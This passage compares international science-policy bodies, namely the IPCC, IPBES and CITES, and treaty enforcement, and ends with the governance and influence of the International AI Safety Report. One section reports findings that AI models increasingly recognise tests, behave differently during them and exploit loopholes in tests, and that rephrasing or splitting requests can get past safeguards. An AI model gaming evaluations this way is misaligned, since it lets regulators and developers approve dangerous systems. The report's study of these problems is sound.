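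But approving a summary does not commit a government to anything. In 2018 the United States approved the summary of a report on 1.5°C of warming but had the minutes record that it did not endorse all the findings. At the climate conference that December it joined Saudi Arabia, Kuwait and Russia in opposing a decision to "welcome" the report. Campaigners have made more use of the summaries' official status by citing them in lawsuits. The International Court of Justice also relied on the panel's reports in its non-binding advisory opinion of July 2025, which said that states have legal duties to protect the climate.

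Approval is also slow, and the IPCC depends on voluntary contributions, which Velasco and colleagues warn may give donors influence over its priorities. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* explains that governments designed the UN Panel on AI to be more independent of them than the IPCC is.

### What the panel contributed to three treaties

The IPCC finished its first assessment in August 1990. That December the General Assembly opened negotiations on a climate convention, and governments signed it in June 1992. This sequence is consistent with the panel having persuaded governments to act, and so is the testimony of Jean Ripert, who chaired the negotiations. He told Agrawala that because the panel was intergovernmental, it had educated many officials about the problem and made them more willing to negotiate.

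Ripert was in a good position to know, although he spoke five years later. UNEP had already called for a treaty in 1985, so the panel did not create the demand for one. In Agrawala's view, the science at that time was probably at least as strong as the ozone science had been when governments signed the Vienna Convention, but no group of influential governments yet wanted a climate convention. If he is right, the panel mattered less for its discoveries than for involving governments in the assessment. Its working group on responses also gave them somewhere to discuss policy before formal talks began.

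The case is weaker for the Kyoto Protocol of 1997. In April 1995 governments agreed to negotiate new limits, eight months before the IPCC completed its second assessment, which found "a discernible human influence on global climate". The assessment may still have affected the talks, since in July 1996 the American delegation endorsed it and announced that the United States would support a binding target, which it had previously resisted. Governments settled the targets by bargaining with one another.

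The panel's influence is easier to trace in the Protocol's accounting rules. Countries had to calculate their emissions with methods that the IPCC had accepted, and convert them into a common unit with its global warming potentials. This number compares the warming from a tonne of a gas, usually over 100 years, with the warming from a tonne of carbon dioxide:

total emissions = tonnes of CO₂ + (tonnes of methane × 21) + (tonnes of nitrous oxide × 310) + …

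On this scale, 100 tonnes of methane counted as 2,100 tonnes of carbon dioxide. The Paris Agreement's rules use a later IPCC figure of 28 for methane. Like the ozone-depleting potentials in the Montreal Protocol, the scale is a blueprint, but for keeping accounts rather than for creating an agency.

The fifth assessment, which the panel completed in 2014, found that warming depends roughly on the total amount of carbon dioxide that people have ever emitted. Stopping the warming therefore requires net emissions of about zero. The Paris Agreement of 2015 includes a version of this idea, a balance between emissions and removals in the second half of the century. Its aim of trying to limit warming to 1.5°C came more from a campaign by small island states than from the assessment. Governments adopted the aim and then asked the IPCC for a report on it.

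### The powers that exist

Each treaty has a different combination of targets and checks.

| | Convention (1992) | Kyoto Protocol (1997) | Paris Agreement (2015) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | Industrialised countries aim to return to 1990 emissions by 2000, without a binding limit | Binding limits for industrialised countries, first for 2008 to 2012 | Every country sets its own target and submits a new one every five years |
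| Reporting | All countries report, industrialised ones in more detail | Industrialised countries report every year | All countries report every two years, with more leeway for the poorest and small islands |
| Expert review | Teams check industrialised countries' reports | Teams can also replace faulty figures with cautious estimates | Teams check reports but may not judge whether a target is adequate |
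| Response to failure | No working compliance body | A committee with an enforcement branch | A committee that cannot impose penalties |

The convention's secretariat in Bonn receives the reports and organises the reviews. Reviewers sometimes visit a country to go through its records with officials, but they do not inspect its factories. The secretariat's main operational power under the convention and the Paris Agreement is the right to receive these reports, which is about as modest as the Ozone Secretariat's power.

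Kyoto's compliance committee had more power on paper. Its facilitative branch gave advice, and its enforcement branch could act against a country that broke the rules. For every tonne a country emitted over its limit, the enforcement branch would deduct 1.3 tonnes from its allowance for the next period. It would also bar the country from selling emission allowances and require a plan for returning to compliance.

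Canada had promised to keep its average emissions from 2008 to 2012 at 6% below their 1990 level. In 2006 South Africa, speaking for developing countries, complained to the facilitative branch that Canada and other countries had not submitted their progress reports. The branch's members could not agree whether to take up the Canadian case. Two years later a review team found that Canada had no working registry, the electronic account for its allowances. The enforcement branch opened a case but dropped it because Canada had set up the registry by the time of the hearing.

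By 2010 Canada's emissions were about 17% above the 1990 level. If emissions had averaged that level over the five years, the country would have exceeded its limit by 23% of its 1990 emissions each year, or 115% in total. With the penalty, it would have owed about 150%, or a year and a half of emissions at the 1990 rate.

Canada never faced this deduction. In December 2011 its environment minister, Peter Kent, announced that Canada would leave the Protocol and claimed that meeting the target would cost about 14 billion Canadian dollars. Any party could leave on a year's notice, and Canada's withdrawal took effect on 15 December 2012, sixteen days before the end of the period, so the committee never ruled on whether Canada had met its target. Even if Canada had stayed, the deduction would have come from a future allowance, and it had already refused a second target.

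The committee did better with Greece. In April 2008 it suspended Greece from emissions trading because of problems with the country's system for estimating emissions, and lifted the suspension that November after Greece fixed them. Greece wanted to take part in the carbon market, so the committee had something to withhold. The IAEA had similar leverage over countries that wanted nuclear assistance.

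The Paris Agreement's committee has twelve members and must be "non-adversarial and non-punitive". It can open a case itself if a country fails to submit a target or a required report. It can then talk to the country, help it find advice or money, recommend a plan, or publish a finding that the country has not submitted the document. It cannot take action against a country for missing its target.

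### Proposals for a stronger body

Some governments wanted a climate regulator before the IPCC had published anything. In March 1989, four months after the panel's first session, 24 countries signed a declaration in The Hague calling for a new or stronger UN authority to combat global warming. The authority could have taken decisions without unanimous agreement, under the supervision of the International Court of Justice. France, Japan, India and Brazil signed, but the United States, the Soviet Union, China and Britain did not. The 1992 climate convention created no such authority.

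Later campaigns called for a world environment organization that would cover more than the climate. UNEP is a UN programme, not a specialized agency like the World Health Organization, and it relies mainly on voluntary contributions. In 1997 Brazil, Germany, Singapore and South Africa proposed a new umbrella organization with UNEP as a major part. France launched another campaign, which 46 countries supported in 2007, but the United States, China, India and Russia did not.

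The best opportunity came at the Rio conference of 2012, where the European Union and many African countries wanted to turn UNEP into a specialized agency. The United States and other governments objected. The governments at the conference settled for giving every UN member a seat on UNEP's governing body and promising UNEP more money from the UN's regular budget.

The proposals failed partly because countries too important to leave out opposed them. American officials did not want another international bureaucracy, and many developing countries feared that rich ones would use the organization to restrict their trade and growth. Supporters also disagreed about what it should do. The political scientist Adil Najam argued in 2003 that reorganizing institutions would not help much if governments were unwilling to pay for environmental protection or keep their promises. Most versions of the plan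 would have coordinated existing treaties better but included no inspectors, so even a successful campaign might not have produced a climate regulator.

### Why the regulator is missing

The most obvious explanation is the cost of cutting emissions. Agrawala points out that a serious response to climate change might require countries to restructure their energy sectors, whereas ozone rules affected a much smaller part of the economy. Peter Usher, who advised Tolba during the ozone negotiations, told Agrawala that "climate change was born in politics".

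Cost explains the lack of enforcement better than it explains the lack of inspectors. Governments accepted regular reports and reviews, which are cheap, but a body that could enforce large emissions cuts would be far more expensive for the countries under it. Governments can estimate most carbon dioxide emissions from the amount of fuel a country burns, so inspections would add less than they do at a nuclear plant, where a few kilograms of missing plutonium could make a bomb.

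Divisions between the great powers also mattered. In July 1997 the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that would seriously harm the American economy or set limits for rich countries but not developing ones. The Kyoto Protocol set no limits for China or India, and President George W. Bush rejected it in 2001. In its history of climate science, the American Institute of Physics calls the result "wholly insufficient".

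But the United States and China worked together on the Paris Agreement and still did not create a regulator. Their shared reluctance to be regulated explains this better than their disagreements do. In the final hours of the negotiations, the American delegation had "shall" changed to "should" in a clause on industrialised countries' targets, because a binding target might have needed the Senate's consent. China and India had long resisted intrusive checks. The United States and the Soviet Union were at least as divided when they approved the IAEA in 1956, but they expected its inspectors to work mainly in other countries. A climate regulator would have to start with the largest emitters, including the United States and China.

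The rule against prescribing policy is a weaker explanation. After Malta proposed it at the General Assembly, the IPCC was allowed to discuss legal instruments and possible elements of a convention in its first two years, yet no climate regulator followed. The signatories of the Hague declaration also did not need a scientific panel to suggest a regulator to them. The rule may keep the panel from pressing for stronger institutions today, but it does not explain why governments rejected them at the start.

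National and regional laws now do some of a regulator's work. Since 2005, power stations and factories in the European Union have had to hand in an allowance for each tonne they emit. Those that do not must pay a fine of at least €100 a tonne and still make up the shortfall. China opened a national carbon market in 2021. These laws came after governments had designed the convention and the Kyoto Protocol, so they cannot explain the original choice not to create an agency, though they may have reduced the demand for one since. National law also enforces the Montreal Protocol, but that treaty restricts trade with countries that stay out. The climate treaties put no such pressure on countries that pass weak laws or none.

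### The stalled seventh assessment

Governments' control over the IPCC has recently become a problem for the panel. Governments have failed to agree on when it should publish the three main volumes of its seventh assessment, on climate science, impacts and ways of cutting emissions. October's session in Addis Ababa was the sixth in a row to end without agreement on the timing, according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026).

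The dispute is about the global stocktake, a review of collective progress that the Paris Agreement requires every five years. The next one ends at a climate conference in late 2028. Basu (2026) reports in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that many developed countries, small island states and the least developed countries want all three volumes by then. Saudi Arabia, Russia, India, China and Kenya have resisted this schedule, arguing that more time would allow more rigorous work and wider participation.

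Bomzan (2026), in *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*, lists the four options that delegates had reached in Addis Ababa.

| Option | Climate science | Impacts | Cutting emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

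The technical part of the stocktake ends in June 2028, so only the volume on climate science would be ready for it under any of these options. The other two could still inform the political decisions at the end of that year. The countries that want a slower schedule have a reasonable point about workload, since the panel chose its authors only in August 2025. But a delay would also let governments review their progress without an official assessment of how to cut emissions.

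The panel works by consensus, so a small group can hold up a decision that most members want. Governments failed to agree on a budget in October, and authors working on the new reports warned about money and the timetable in an open letter (Berwyn, 2026, *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*). At an online session that ended on 4 December, governments approved a budget for 2027 but put off a decision on the schedule until a meeting in Singapore in March (Carbon Brief, 2026, *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks*). The budget is $11.7 million (La Nación, *ONU aprueba presupuesto para informes climáticos*).

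Jim Skea, the panel's chair, had warned in April that it could publish everything by the end of 2028 only if governments decided before the end of 2026. If he was right, postponing the decision has already given the slower group much of what it wanted. Robert Vautard, who co-chairs the working group on climate science, said the panel could continue working only "under very difficult conditions".

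### The American withdrawals

On 7 January 2026 President Trump ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organizations, 31 of them connected with the UN. The list left out the ozone treaties but included the 1992 climate convention, the IPCC and IPBES, and withdrawal does not mean the same thing for all three.

The climate convention is a treaty, and withdrawal takes effect one year after a country notifies the UN. The American exit is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). The United States had already left the Paris Agreement on 27 January 2026, under an order Trump signed a year earlier.

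The IPCC has no treaty that a country can leave, and its rules define its members as the countries that belong to the UN or WMO. The United States therefore arguably remains a member while it stays in the UN. In practice, withdrawal means it stops sending delegates and money. American officials had already missed the panel's session in February 2025. American scientists can still become authors, because observer organizations may nominate them. IPBES also has no treaty of its own. It was one of the few global biodiversity bodies in which the United States had a full seat, because the United States has never ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity.

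The American absence deprives the IPCC of a major donor and one of the countries with the most expertise in climate science. It did not cause the dispute over the panel's schedule, which began in 2024, when the United States was still taking part.

For the second year running, the United States sent no delegation to the annual climate conference, held in Turkey in November (Gelles and Friedman, 2026, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*). Democrats had just won control of Congress, and American politicians at the conference promised that the country would return to the Paris Agreement "with humility" (Volcovici, 2026, *Absent officially, unofficially 'America is all in' at COP31*). Congress cannot do this by itself. Only parties to the convention may join the Paris Agreement, so after the exit in 2027 a future president would first have to bring the country back into the convention. American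 lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 consent would still be enough.

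## The biodiversity platform IPBES, founded after the treaties it serves

The IPCC was already at work when governments began negotiating a climate treaty, but the biodiversity treaties came before IPBES, the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform on Biodiversity and Ecosystem Services. Governments signed the Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species (CITES) in 1973 and the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992, and created IPBES only in 2012. IPBES therefore can't have been a forerunner of either treaty, though it could still have led governments to strengthen them.

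### Why governments wanted another panel

The 1992 convention already had a scientific committee, but its members were government delegates, its meetings often turned into negotiations, and it lacked the means to review thousands of studies. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment of 2005 carried out such a review with more than 1,300 experts, but governments did not approve its findings and nobody had arranged a second edition. In January 2005 the French president, Jacques Chirac, called for a biodiversity equivalent of the IPCC.

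Several developing countries resisted creating a new body. They thought the existing committee could do the job, and feared that scientists from rich countries would dominate the new body. Some also worried that it would interfere with how they used their own forests and wildlife.

Governments needed three meetings to agree to create the platform. At the third, in Busan, South Korea, in June 2010, delegates were still considering whether to create a platform, only strengthen existing bodies, or do both, according to APN, a network for environmental research in Asia and the Pacific. Both options that included a new platform barred it from duplicating or replacing the work of existing treaties and UN bodies. IISD's *Summary report, 7–11 June 2010* (2010) records that the delegates decided to create one and agreed that it should be scientifically independent and work with existing initiatives.

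The General Assembly only "took note" of this decision, and the UN's lawyers thought this did not make the platform a UN body. The participating states founded it themselves in April 2012. UNEP employs the secretariat's staff in Bonn, but they answer only to the platform's members on policy, according to IPBES's account of its history.

### How IPBES works

The 152 member governments of IPBES meet in a plenary that chooses the subjects of reports, sets the budget and approves each summary line by line, as the IPCC's plenary does. A Multidisciplinary Expert Panel of 25 people, five from each of the UN's five regions, oversees the scientific work and selects the authors. The money comes from voluntary contributions to a trust fund, so the platform lost a donor as well as a member when the United States withdrew in January 2026.

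The platform has four functions: assessing evidence, identifying gaps in knowledge and encouraging others to fill them, helping governments find and use policy tools, and training people to take part in assessments. Developing countries had pressed especially for the training. The four functions go further than the IPCC's main job, but they include no operational powers. IPBES cannot demand data from governments or check what they do.

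IPBES also uses indigenous and local knowledge, such as what hunters and farmers have noticed about the animals and plants they depend on. It holds workshops with indigenous communities and reviews records of what they know. The 2019 Global Assessment found that nature was declining more slowly on indigenous peoples' lands than elsewhere, but that 72% of the communities' own indicators were getting worse. Such knowledge can cover places scientists have never surveyed, but it is harder to combine into a global figure because each community watches different things.

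### One million threatened species

The Global Assessment, which governments approved in Paris in May 2019, took 145 authors three years. Its best-known finding was that around one million species face extinction, many of them within decades. The International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), which keeps the Red List of threatened species, then listed only about 27,000. The larger number was an extrapolation.

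| Group | Estimated number of species | Share threatened | Threatened species |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insects | 5.5 million | 10% | 550,000 |
| Other animals and plants | 2.6 million | 25% | 650,000 |
| Total | 8.1 million | | 1.2 million |

They rounded the total down to one million. The 25% is an average for groups that IUCN had examined thoroughly, such as birds and amphibians. The 10% for insects is much less certain because it rests largely on a few European insect groups. The authors called it tentative. If the true share for insects were 5%, the total would be about 925,000, and if it were 20%, about 1.75 million. Scientists have not yet named most of the species in the estimate.

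"Threatened" also includes species classed as vulnerable on the Red List, some of which may survive for a long time without help. The estimate is reasonable as an order of magnitude, but the phrase "one million species face extinction" makes it sound like a count.

### What the Kunming-Montreal targets require

In December 2022 the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity adopted the Kunming-Montreal framework, with four goals for 2050 and 23 targets for 2030. The best-known target is to conserve 30% of the world's land and sea. The text presents the framework as a response to the Global Assessment and repeats its estimate of one million threatened species.

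Governments had planned to negotiate the targets before IPBES published its Global Assessment. Their previous set, adopted in Aichi, Japan, in 2010, ran out in 2020, and they agreed on how to prepare the next one in November 2018, six months before the assessment came out.

The content of the targets is also weak evidence of the report's influence. The report ranked five direct causes of biodiversity loss: changes in the use of land and sea, direct exploitation such as fishing and logging, climate change, pollution, and invasive species. The 2022 targets address all five, but so did those of 2010. The 30% figure came mainly from a campaign by conservation groups and a coalition of governments led by France and Costa Rica, much as small island states had campaigned for the 1.5°C limit. The report probably had a modest persuasive effect, by making the negotiations more urgent and giving delegates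 an official description of the problem.

The targets apply to the world as a whole, so they do not bind any single country to protect 30% of its territory. The framework is a decision of the convention's members rather than a treaty. The convention obliges each country to have a national biodiversity strategy and to report on what it has done. The framework calls for countries to align these strategies with the targets and to report in 2026 and 2029, after which governments review their collective progress. These arrangements must be "non-intrusive" and "non-punitive". Governments had fully met none of the twenty Aichi targets by 2020, and faced no penalty.

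### How CITES suspends trade

CITES has much stronger powers over a narrower problem, the cross-border trade in about 40,000 species. The Congressional Research Service's *The Convention on International Trade in Endangered Species* explains that the treaty bans commercial trade in one list of species, those threatened with extinction, with rare exceptions. Trade in species on a second, much longer list is legal but controlled, so that it does not cause them to decline. National authorities issue trade permits and customs officers check them.

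If a country persistently breaks the rules, the Standing Committee, a group of member states, can recommend that all members stop trading with it in one listed species or in all of them. The CITES compliance guide describes this as a step for unresolved cases in which a country shows no intention of complying. Before that, the committee can offer help, issue a warning or ask for a plan. It can send a mission to verify the facts only if the country invites one.

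Mexico's case shows how quickly a suspension can work. The vaquita is a small porpoise found only in the Gulf of California, and about ten are left. They drown in nets that fishermen set illegally for totoaba, a large fish whose swim bladder sells for high prices in China. The committee gave Mexico until 28 February 2023 to submit a plan for keeping the fishermen's boats out of the vaquita's refuge.

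Mexico submitted its plan a day early, but the secretariat judged it inadequate because it lacked clear timeframes and milestones. On 27 March the secretariat told all members to suspend commercial trade with Mexico in every listed species, according to CITES's *Compliance action plan of Mexico on Totoaba (Totoaba macdonaldi)* (2023). The suspension affected people who had nothing to do with totoaba, including makers of exotic leather boots in Guanajuato, who had containers stopped, as Serma's *CITES lifts restrictions that would affect exotic boots* (2023) reported.

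A high-level Mexican delegation arrived in Geneva the same day and spent four days revising the plan with the secretariat. CITES's *Withdrawal of a recommendation to suspend trade* (2023) lifted the suspension on 13 April, after 17 days.

The sanction led Mexico to write a better plan, but the secretariat had not checked whether the fishing had stopped. Observers had counted 117 boats in the protected zone on one day in 2021 and 30 on a day in February 2023, according to National Geographic.

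CITES's power also has a thin legal basis. John Scanlon, who ran the secretariat from 2010 to 2018, notes that the treaty allows its members to make recommendations but does not specify what happens if a country ignores them. The text does not oblige other members to suspend trade, but they usually do, a practice that goes back to the 1980s. Scanlon thinks the practice has made countries carry out the treaty much faster, but warns that the committee has applied it inconsistently and sometimes too hastily. No country has yet challenged a suspension at the World Trade Organization.

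Suspensions work best on a government that has valuable exports to lose and enough officials to fix the problem. Voigt and Scanlon counted 31 in force, all against developing countries. Some last for years. A list from METI, Japan's trade ministry, shows one from June 2010 on an orchid from Belize and one from May 2013 on all listed species from Afghanistan, which had not sent its annual reports. In an earlier review by CITES, countries under long suspensions often blamed a lack of money or technical staff. Of 24 such countries, only four had adequate laws.

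The lack of inspectors matters most when a government's paperwork is in doubt. Cambodia exports long-tailed macaques for medical research, and dealers may be passing off wild monkeys as farm-bred ones. Flynn (2026) reports in *Cambodia was told to clean up its monkey trade* that in October 2026, almost a year after recommending reforms, the secretariat said it could neither confirm nor rule out fraud or corruption in the trade.

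Scientists do take part in these decisions, but they work for CITES itself. Its Animals and Plants Committees identify species that a country may be exporting too heavily, and a case can end in a suspension if the country does not resolve it. CITES's *Review of Significant Trade in specimens of Appendix-II species* listed 91 combinations of species and country under review. As with the technical panel of the Montreal Protocol, experts judge particular cases and governments decide the penalty.

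### Could IPBES have led to a regulator?

When IPBES was founded in 2012, existing treaties left little room for a new regulator. CITES regulated trade, the 1992 Convention on Biological Diversity dealt with conservation in general, and other treaties covered wetlands and migratory species. Each had its own secretariat, budget and meetings. To turn IPBES into a regulator, governments would have had to take work away from these bodies, which the options at Busan had ruled out.

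CITES had also acquired its powers without an intergovernmental science panel. IUCN, whose members include governments and conservation groups, called for the treaty in 1963 and wrote the early drafts. Those drafts were closer to a blueprint for regulation than anything IPBES has done, although IUCN was campaigning for a treaty as well as supplying expertise.

IPBES could still have persuaded governments to give the 1992 convention some of the powers that CITES has. Governments had the chance in 2022, when the Global Assessment was already available to them, but chose a review without penalties. A stronger system would have had to examine how countries manage their farms, forests and fisheries, but the convention affirms that states have sovereign rights over their own natural resources. The trade that CITES covers is easier to regulate because importing countries can act at their own borders.

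The founders of IPBES designed it to serve existing treaties, so the lack of a new regulator is only weak evidence about what panels can do. The weak targets of 2022 are better evidence, because on those targets the platform had a real chance to change what governments were willing to accept.

### Why some problems have no treaty

Studies of environmental treaties mostly examine the successes, but the political scientist Radoslav Dimitrov (2006) also looked at failures. In *Science and international environmental policy*, he compared two problems on which governments had agreed treaties, ozone loss and acid rain, with two on which they had not, deforestation and the decline of coral reefs. He separated knowledge about a problem's extent from knowledge about its causes and its consequences.

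| Problem | Treaty | Knowledge of the problem's extent | Knowledge of harm across borders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone loss | Yes | Uncertain when governments first agreed | Strong |
| Acid rain | Yes | Incomplete | Strong |
| Deforestation | No | Detailed and regularly updated | Weak |
| Coral reefs | No | Patchy, with much anecdotal evidence | Very weak |

Dimitrov concluded that to reach agreement, governments need a shared understanding of the harm a problem does across borders, but not conclusive evidence of its extent or causes. If he is right, a panel may document a problem thoroughly and still give governments no reason to act together. Most deforestation damage that scientists could demonstrate was local or national, which let Brazil and others argue that forests were a national resource.

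The comparison also raises a problem for Haas, who credits a network of experts with the ozone treaties. Dimitrov, Sprinz and colleagues (2007) point out in *International Nonregimes* that such networks were also active on coral reefs, where no treaty followed.

Four cases are very few, though. If two of four problems have treaties and two have good evidence of cross-border harm, the two pairs will match by chance one time in six. Dimitrov considered several kinds of knowledge, which gave him more than one opportunity to find a match.

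The lack of a deforestation treaty also has other explanations. Dimitrov and colleagues list American opposition, the logging and farming industries, and the heavier burden a treaty would place on countries with large forests. Governments discussed forests for some fifteen years and in 2000 set up a UN forum that they explicitly barred from making policy. Opponents of a treaty wanted a weak forum that could not interfere with them, while some supporters, including Canada and France, thought a weak forum would make everyone see the need for a treaty.

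Coral reefs are a better test, because the usual obstacles were missing. No industry lobbied against protection, tourism companies stood to gain from it, and the United States, Japan, France and Australia all supported international efforts. Yet no government proposed a treaty, and the scientific assessments did not cover the consequences of reef decline. But the harm may be mostly local, in which case better science would not have produced a treaty either, so the case cannot show whether the gap in the assessments was the reason there was none.

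Some treaties also fit the theory badly. Governments signed the Convention on Biological Diversity in 1992 with little evidence of how the loss of species in one country harms people in another. Two years later they signed a convention on desertification, a largely local problem, mainly because African countries wanted one and hoped it would bring them aid.

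## The International AI Safety Report

If Dimitrov is right, governments are unlikely to agree on controls for AI until they share an understanding of how it could harm people across borders. They started the Safety Report to build that understanding. Since 2024 it has appeared in an interim version and two full editions, each with nominees from about 30 countries on its advisory panel. But it has no basis in any treaty, and the British government supplies most of the staff who keep it running.

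### From Bletchley to New Delhi

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, 30 countries agreed to support a report on what the most advanced AI systems could do and what risks they posed. The United Kingdom, as host, commissioned Bengio to produce it, according to the UK government's *International AI Safety Report 2025*. The original plan was for only one report in two versions, both due in 2024.

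| Edition | Who nominated members of the advisory panel | Experts involved |
|---|---|---|
| Interim report, May 2024 | 30 countries, the EU and the UN | 75 |
| First full report, January 2025 | 30 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | 96 |
| Second full report, February 2026 | 29 countries, the EU, the UN and the OECD | More than 100 |

The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and agents that can do many different tasks. It leaves out facial recognition and the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) narrowed the scope further to concentrate on risks from the most capable systems, dropping bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition had covered. One reason was to complement the UN Panel, which Bengio also co-chairs (Xinhua, *UN scientific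 panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026).

Keeping up with the technology has been difficult. Work on the first full edition ended on 5 December 2024. Before it was published, the AI company OpenAI announced early results from a model called o3, which did much better than earlier models at programming and scientific reasoning. Bengio (2025) had to add a note to *International AI Safety Report*, saying that o3 had achieved a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought out of reach.

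That October, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl concluded in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that one report a year was not enough. They published a short update on capabilities and risks, and another on risk management in November. According to the 2026 edition, AI agents could by then reliably complete some coding tasks that would take a programmer about half an hour, up from less than ten minutes a year earlier. At that pace, a year-old edition would understate this ability by a factor of about three.

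### The chair has the last word

Bengio has more control over the Safety Report than the IPCC's chair has over IPCC assessments. He decides the report's scope, chooses its writers and settles the final wording, under the rules in the UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024). The more than 30 writers of the 2026 edition came mostly from universities and research institutes. They sent early drafts to outside specialists and a fuller draft to the advisory panel, a group of senior researchers, companies and civil society organizations. They then decided which comments to accept.

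Each participating government names one person to the panel. For the January 2025 edition, the United States chose an official from its Commerce Department, Canada its chief science adviser, China a researcher from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Japan a Sony executive. The panel must meet at least twice while an edition is being prepared. Members can criticise a draft but cannot block or rewrite it. If they still disagree with the near-final text, they can have their objection printed in a footnote or appendix.

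The interim *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (Bengio, 2024) recorded objections from only one country, none of which disputed a scientific finding. Ireland's nominee, Ciarán Seoighe, thought the report's tone was so negative that policymakers might conclude nothing they did would help. He also wanted later editions to discuss assessments of human rights and how regulation could reduce risks to society.

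In an IPCC approval session, Ireland could have held up the summary until the authors offered a compromise. The Safety Report's procedure is much faster, and it protects the kind of awkward finding that governments cut from the IPCC's summary in 2014. But governments have not agreed to the contents. Each full edition has a disclaimer that the report does not necessarily represent the views of the governments that supported it, so a diplomat in later talks can reject any sentence without contradicting an earlier commitment.

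Pouget and Dennis criticise the United Kingdom for setting these rules unilaterally, but the UK government says the chair and the panel agreed on them.

Companies had no part in the interim report because Bengio wanted to avoid conflicts of interest. He later invited them to send evidence, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft reviewed the 2025 edition. OpenAI joined them for the 2026 edition. The Chinese developer Zhipu reviewed the 2025 edition but not the 2026 one.

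### No treaty and no permanent home

The Safety Report has no legal personality, so it cannot hire staff, own property or sign an agreement. The British Crown owns the copyright. Nine of the fourteen people in the secretariat for the 2026 edition worked for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The other five worked for Mila, the research institute in Quebec that Bengio founded. Under the rules, other governments are asked to nominate experts but not to contribute money.

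The UK has promised to provide the secretariat "until a suitable long-term international home is agreed". It originally planned only for 2024, then confirmed Bengio as chair for 2025. In August 2024, Pouget and Dennis suggested three possible hosts: the network of national AI safety institutes, which had an uncertain future; the OECD, which excluded much of the world; and the International Science Council (an association of scientific bodies), which had weaker funding. Dennis was working for the secretariat by the time the first full edition appeared.

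None of the three had taken over by February 2026, when *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) still placed the secretariat in the UK institute.

The summits that gave the Safety Report its mandate and its main audience are not much more secure. Velasco, Schuler and colleagues observe in *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (2026) that the series still has informal governance, an ad hoc secretariat and an agenda that depends on the host. Their co-authors include Bengio and two members of the Safety Report's secretariat, so the criticism comes partly from people who have to work with this arrangement. Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in June 2027, according to BAKOM's *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). No rule obliges Switzerland or any later host to give the Safety Report a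 place on the programme.

The IPCC also depends on voluntary contributions, but its member governments would have to decide to close it, whereas the British government could on its own end its support for the Safety Report.

### Tests that a model can recognise

The 2026 edition's findings on testing matter most for the design of a regulator. Before releasing a model, developers test whether it could, for example, help somebody make a biological weapon. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evaluation gap", in which test results do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous a model will be in practice. They also report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests. A dangerous ability could therefore go unnoticed until after release.

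An AI model that recognises a test may behave better during it, so a regulator that licensed models on the basis of such tests could approve a dangerous one. Nuclear inspectors do not have this problem, because their presence does not change the weight of plutonium.

The edition also describes the limits of safeguards, which in AI are protective measures in and around a model, not inspections like the IAEA's. Tricking models into producing harmful material had become harder, but users could still sometimes do it by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. Developers can use several safeguards together, so that one may catch what another misses. This approach helps less with open-weight models, which anyone can download, because users can remove the safeguards more easily and the developer cannot recall copies people already have.

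Most risk management was still voluntary. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated frameworks describing how they planned to handle the risks of more capable models. The number of companies with such frameworks more than doubled that year, but the frameworks' effectiveness was uncertain, according to AAP's *Second Key Update of the International AI Safety Report released*.

These findings can support opposite conclusions about an agency. One government might decide that companies should no longer test their own products, while another might object that international inspectors would have no reliable test to use. Opponents of a nuclear test ban made a similar objection in 1959. Bengio and colleagues take neither side. They describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments that act early may adopt ineffective measures, and those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected.

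### The United States drops out

The United States had a nominee on the panel for the interim report and the first full edition. In July 2025 the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* still listed Abby Warren, a Commerce Department lawyer, as the American nominee. The 2026 edition lists no American representative. Bengio confirmed that the United States had commented on earlier drafts but declined to back the final version.

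The Commerce Department did not respond to a journalist's request for comment, so it is unclear whether officials disliked the contents or did not want to support another international project. The second explanation is plausible because the edition came out less than a month after President Trump ordered the US to withdraw from the IPCC and 65 other organizations.

The other 29 countries, including China, stayed. American researchers and companies also continued to take part, and the departure did little practical damage because the United States had never been responsible for the secretariat. The political damage from losing official American support is harder to repair. The assessment is meant to persuade governments, and it most needs to persuade the United States because many of the leading AI developers are American, and an agency that could not inspect them would have little to do.

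American support for the Safety Report had not meant much agreement on policy anyway. In February 2025, two weeks after the first full edition appeared, the United States and the United Kingdom, which was running the report's secretariat, both refused to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit.

### Laws and codes that draw on it

Governments have publicised the Safety Report widely. The Australian government's web page *International AI safety report 2026*, for example, summarises the findings and names the Australian on the panel. This is evidence that officials know about the report, but not that it has changed their minds.

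The evidence from California is better. In June 2025 a group of experts advising the governor published a report on policy for advanced AI. It cited the Safety Report and used its three categories of risk: malicious use, malfunctions and effects on society as a whole. That September California passed a law requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. The law's opening section refers to the group's principles.

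The Safety Report thus contributed indirectly to the reasoning behind a law. Demand for that law came earlier, since a California senator had introduced a stricter bill in February 2024, three months before the interim report. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford University wrote for both the Safety Report and the California group. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the California group's three leaders, had proposed an international panel on AI safety with Suleyman in 2023.

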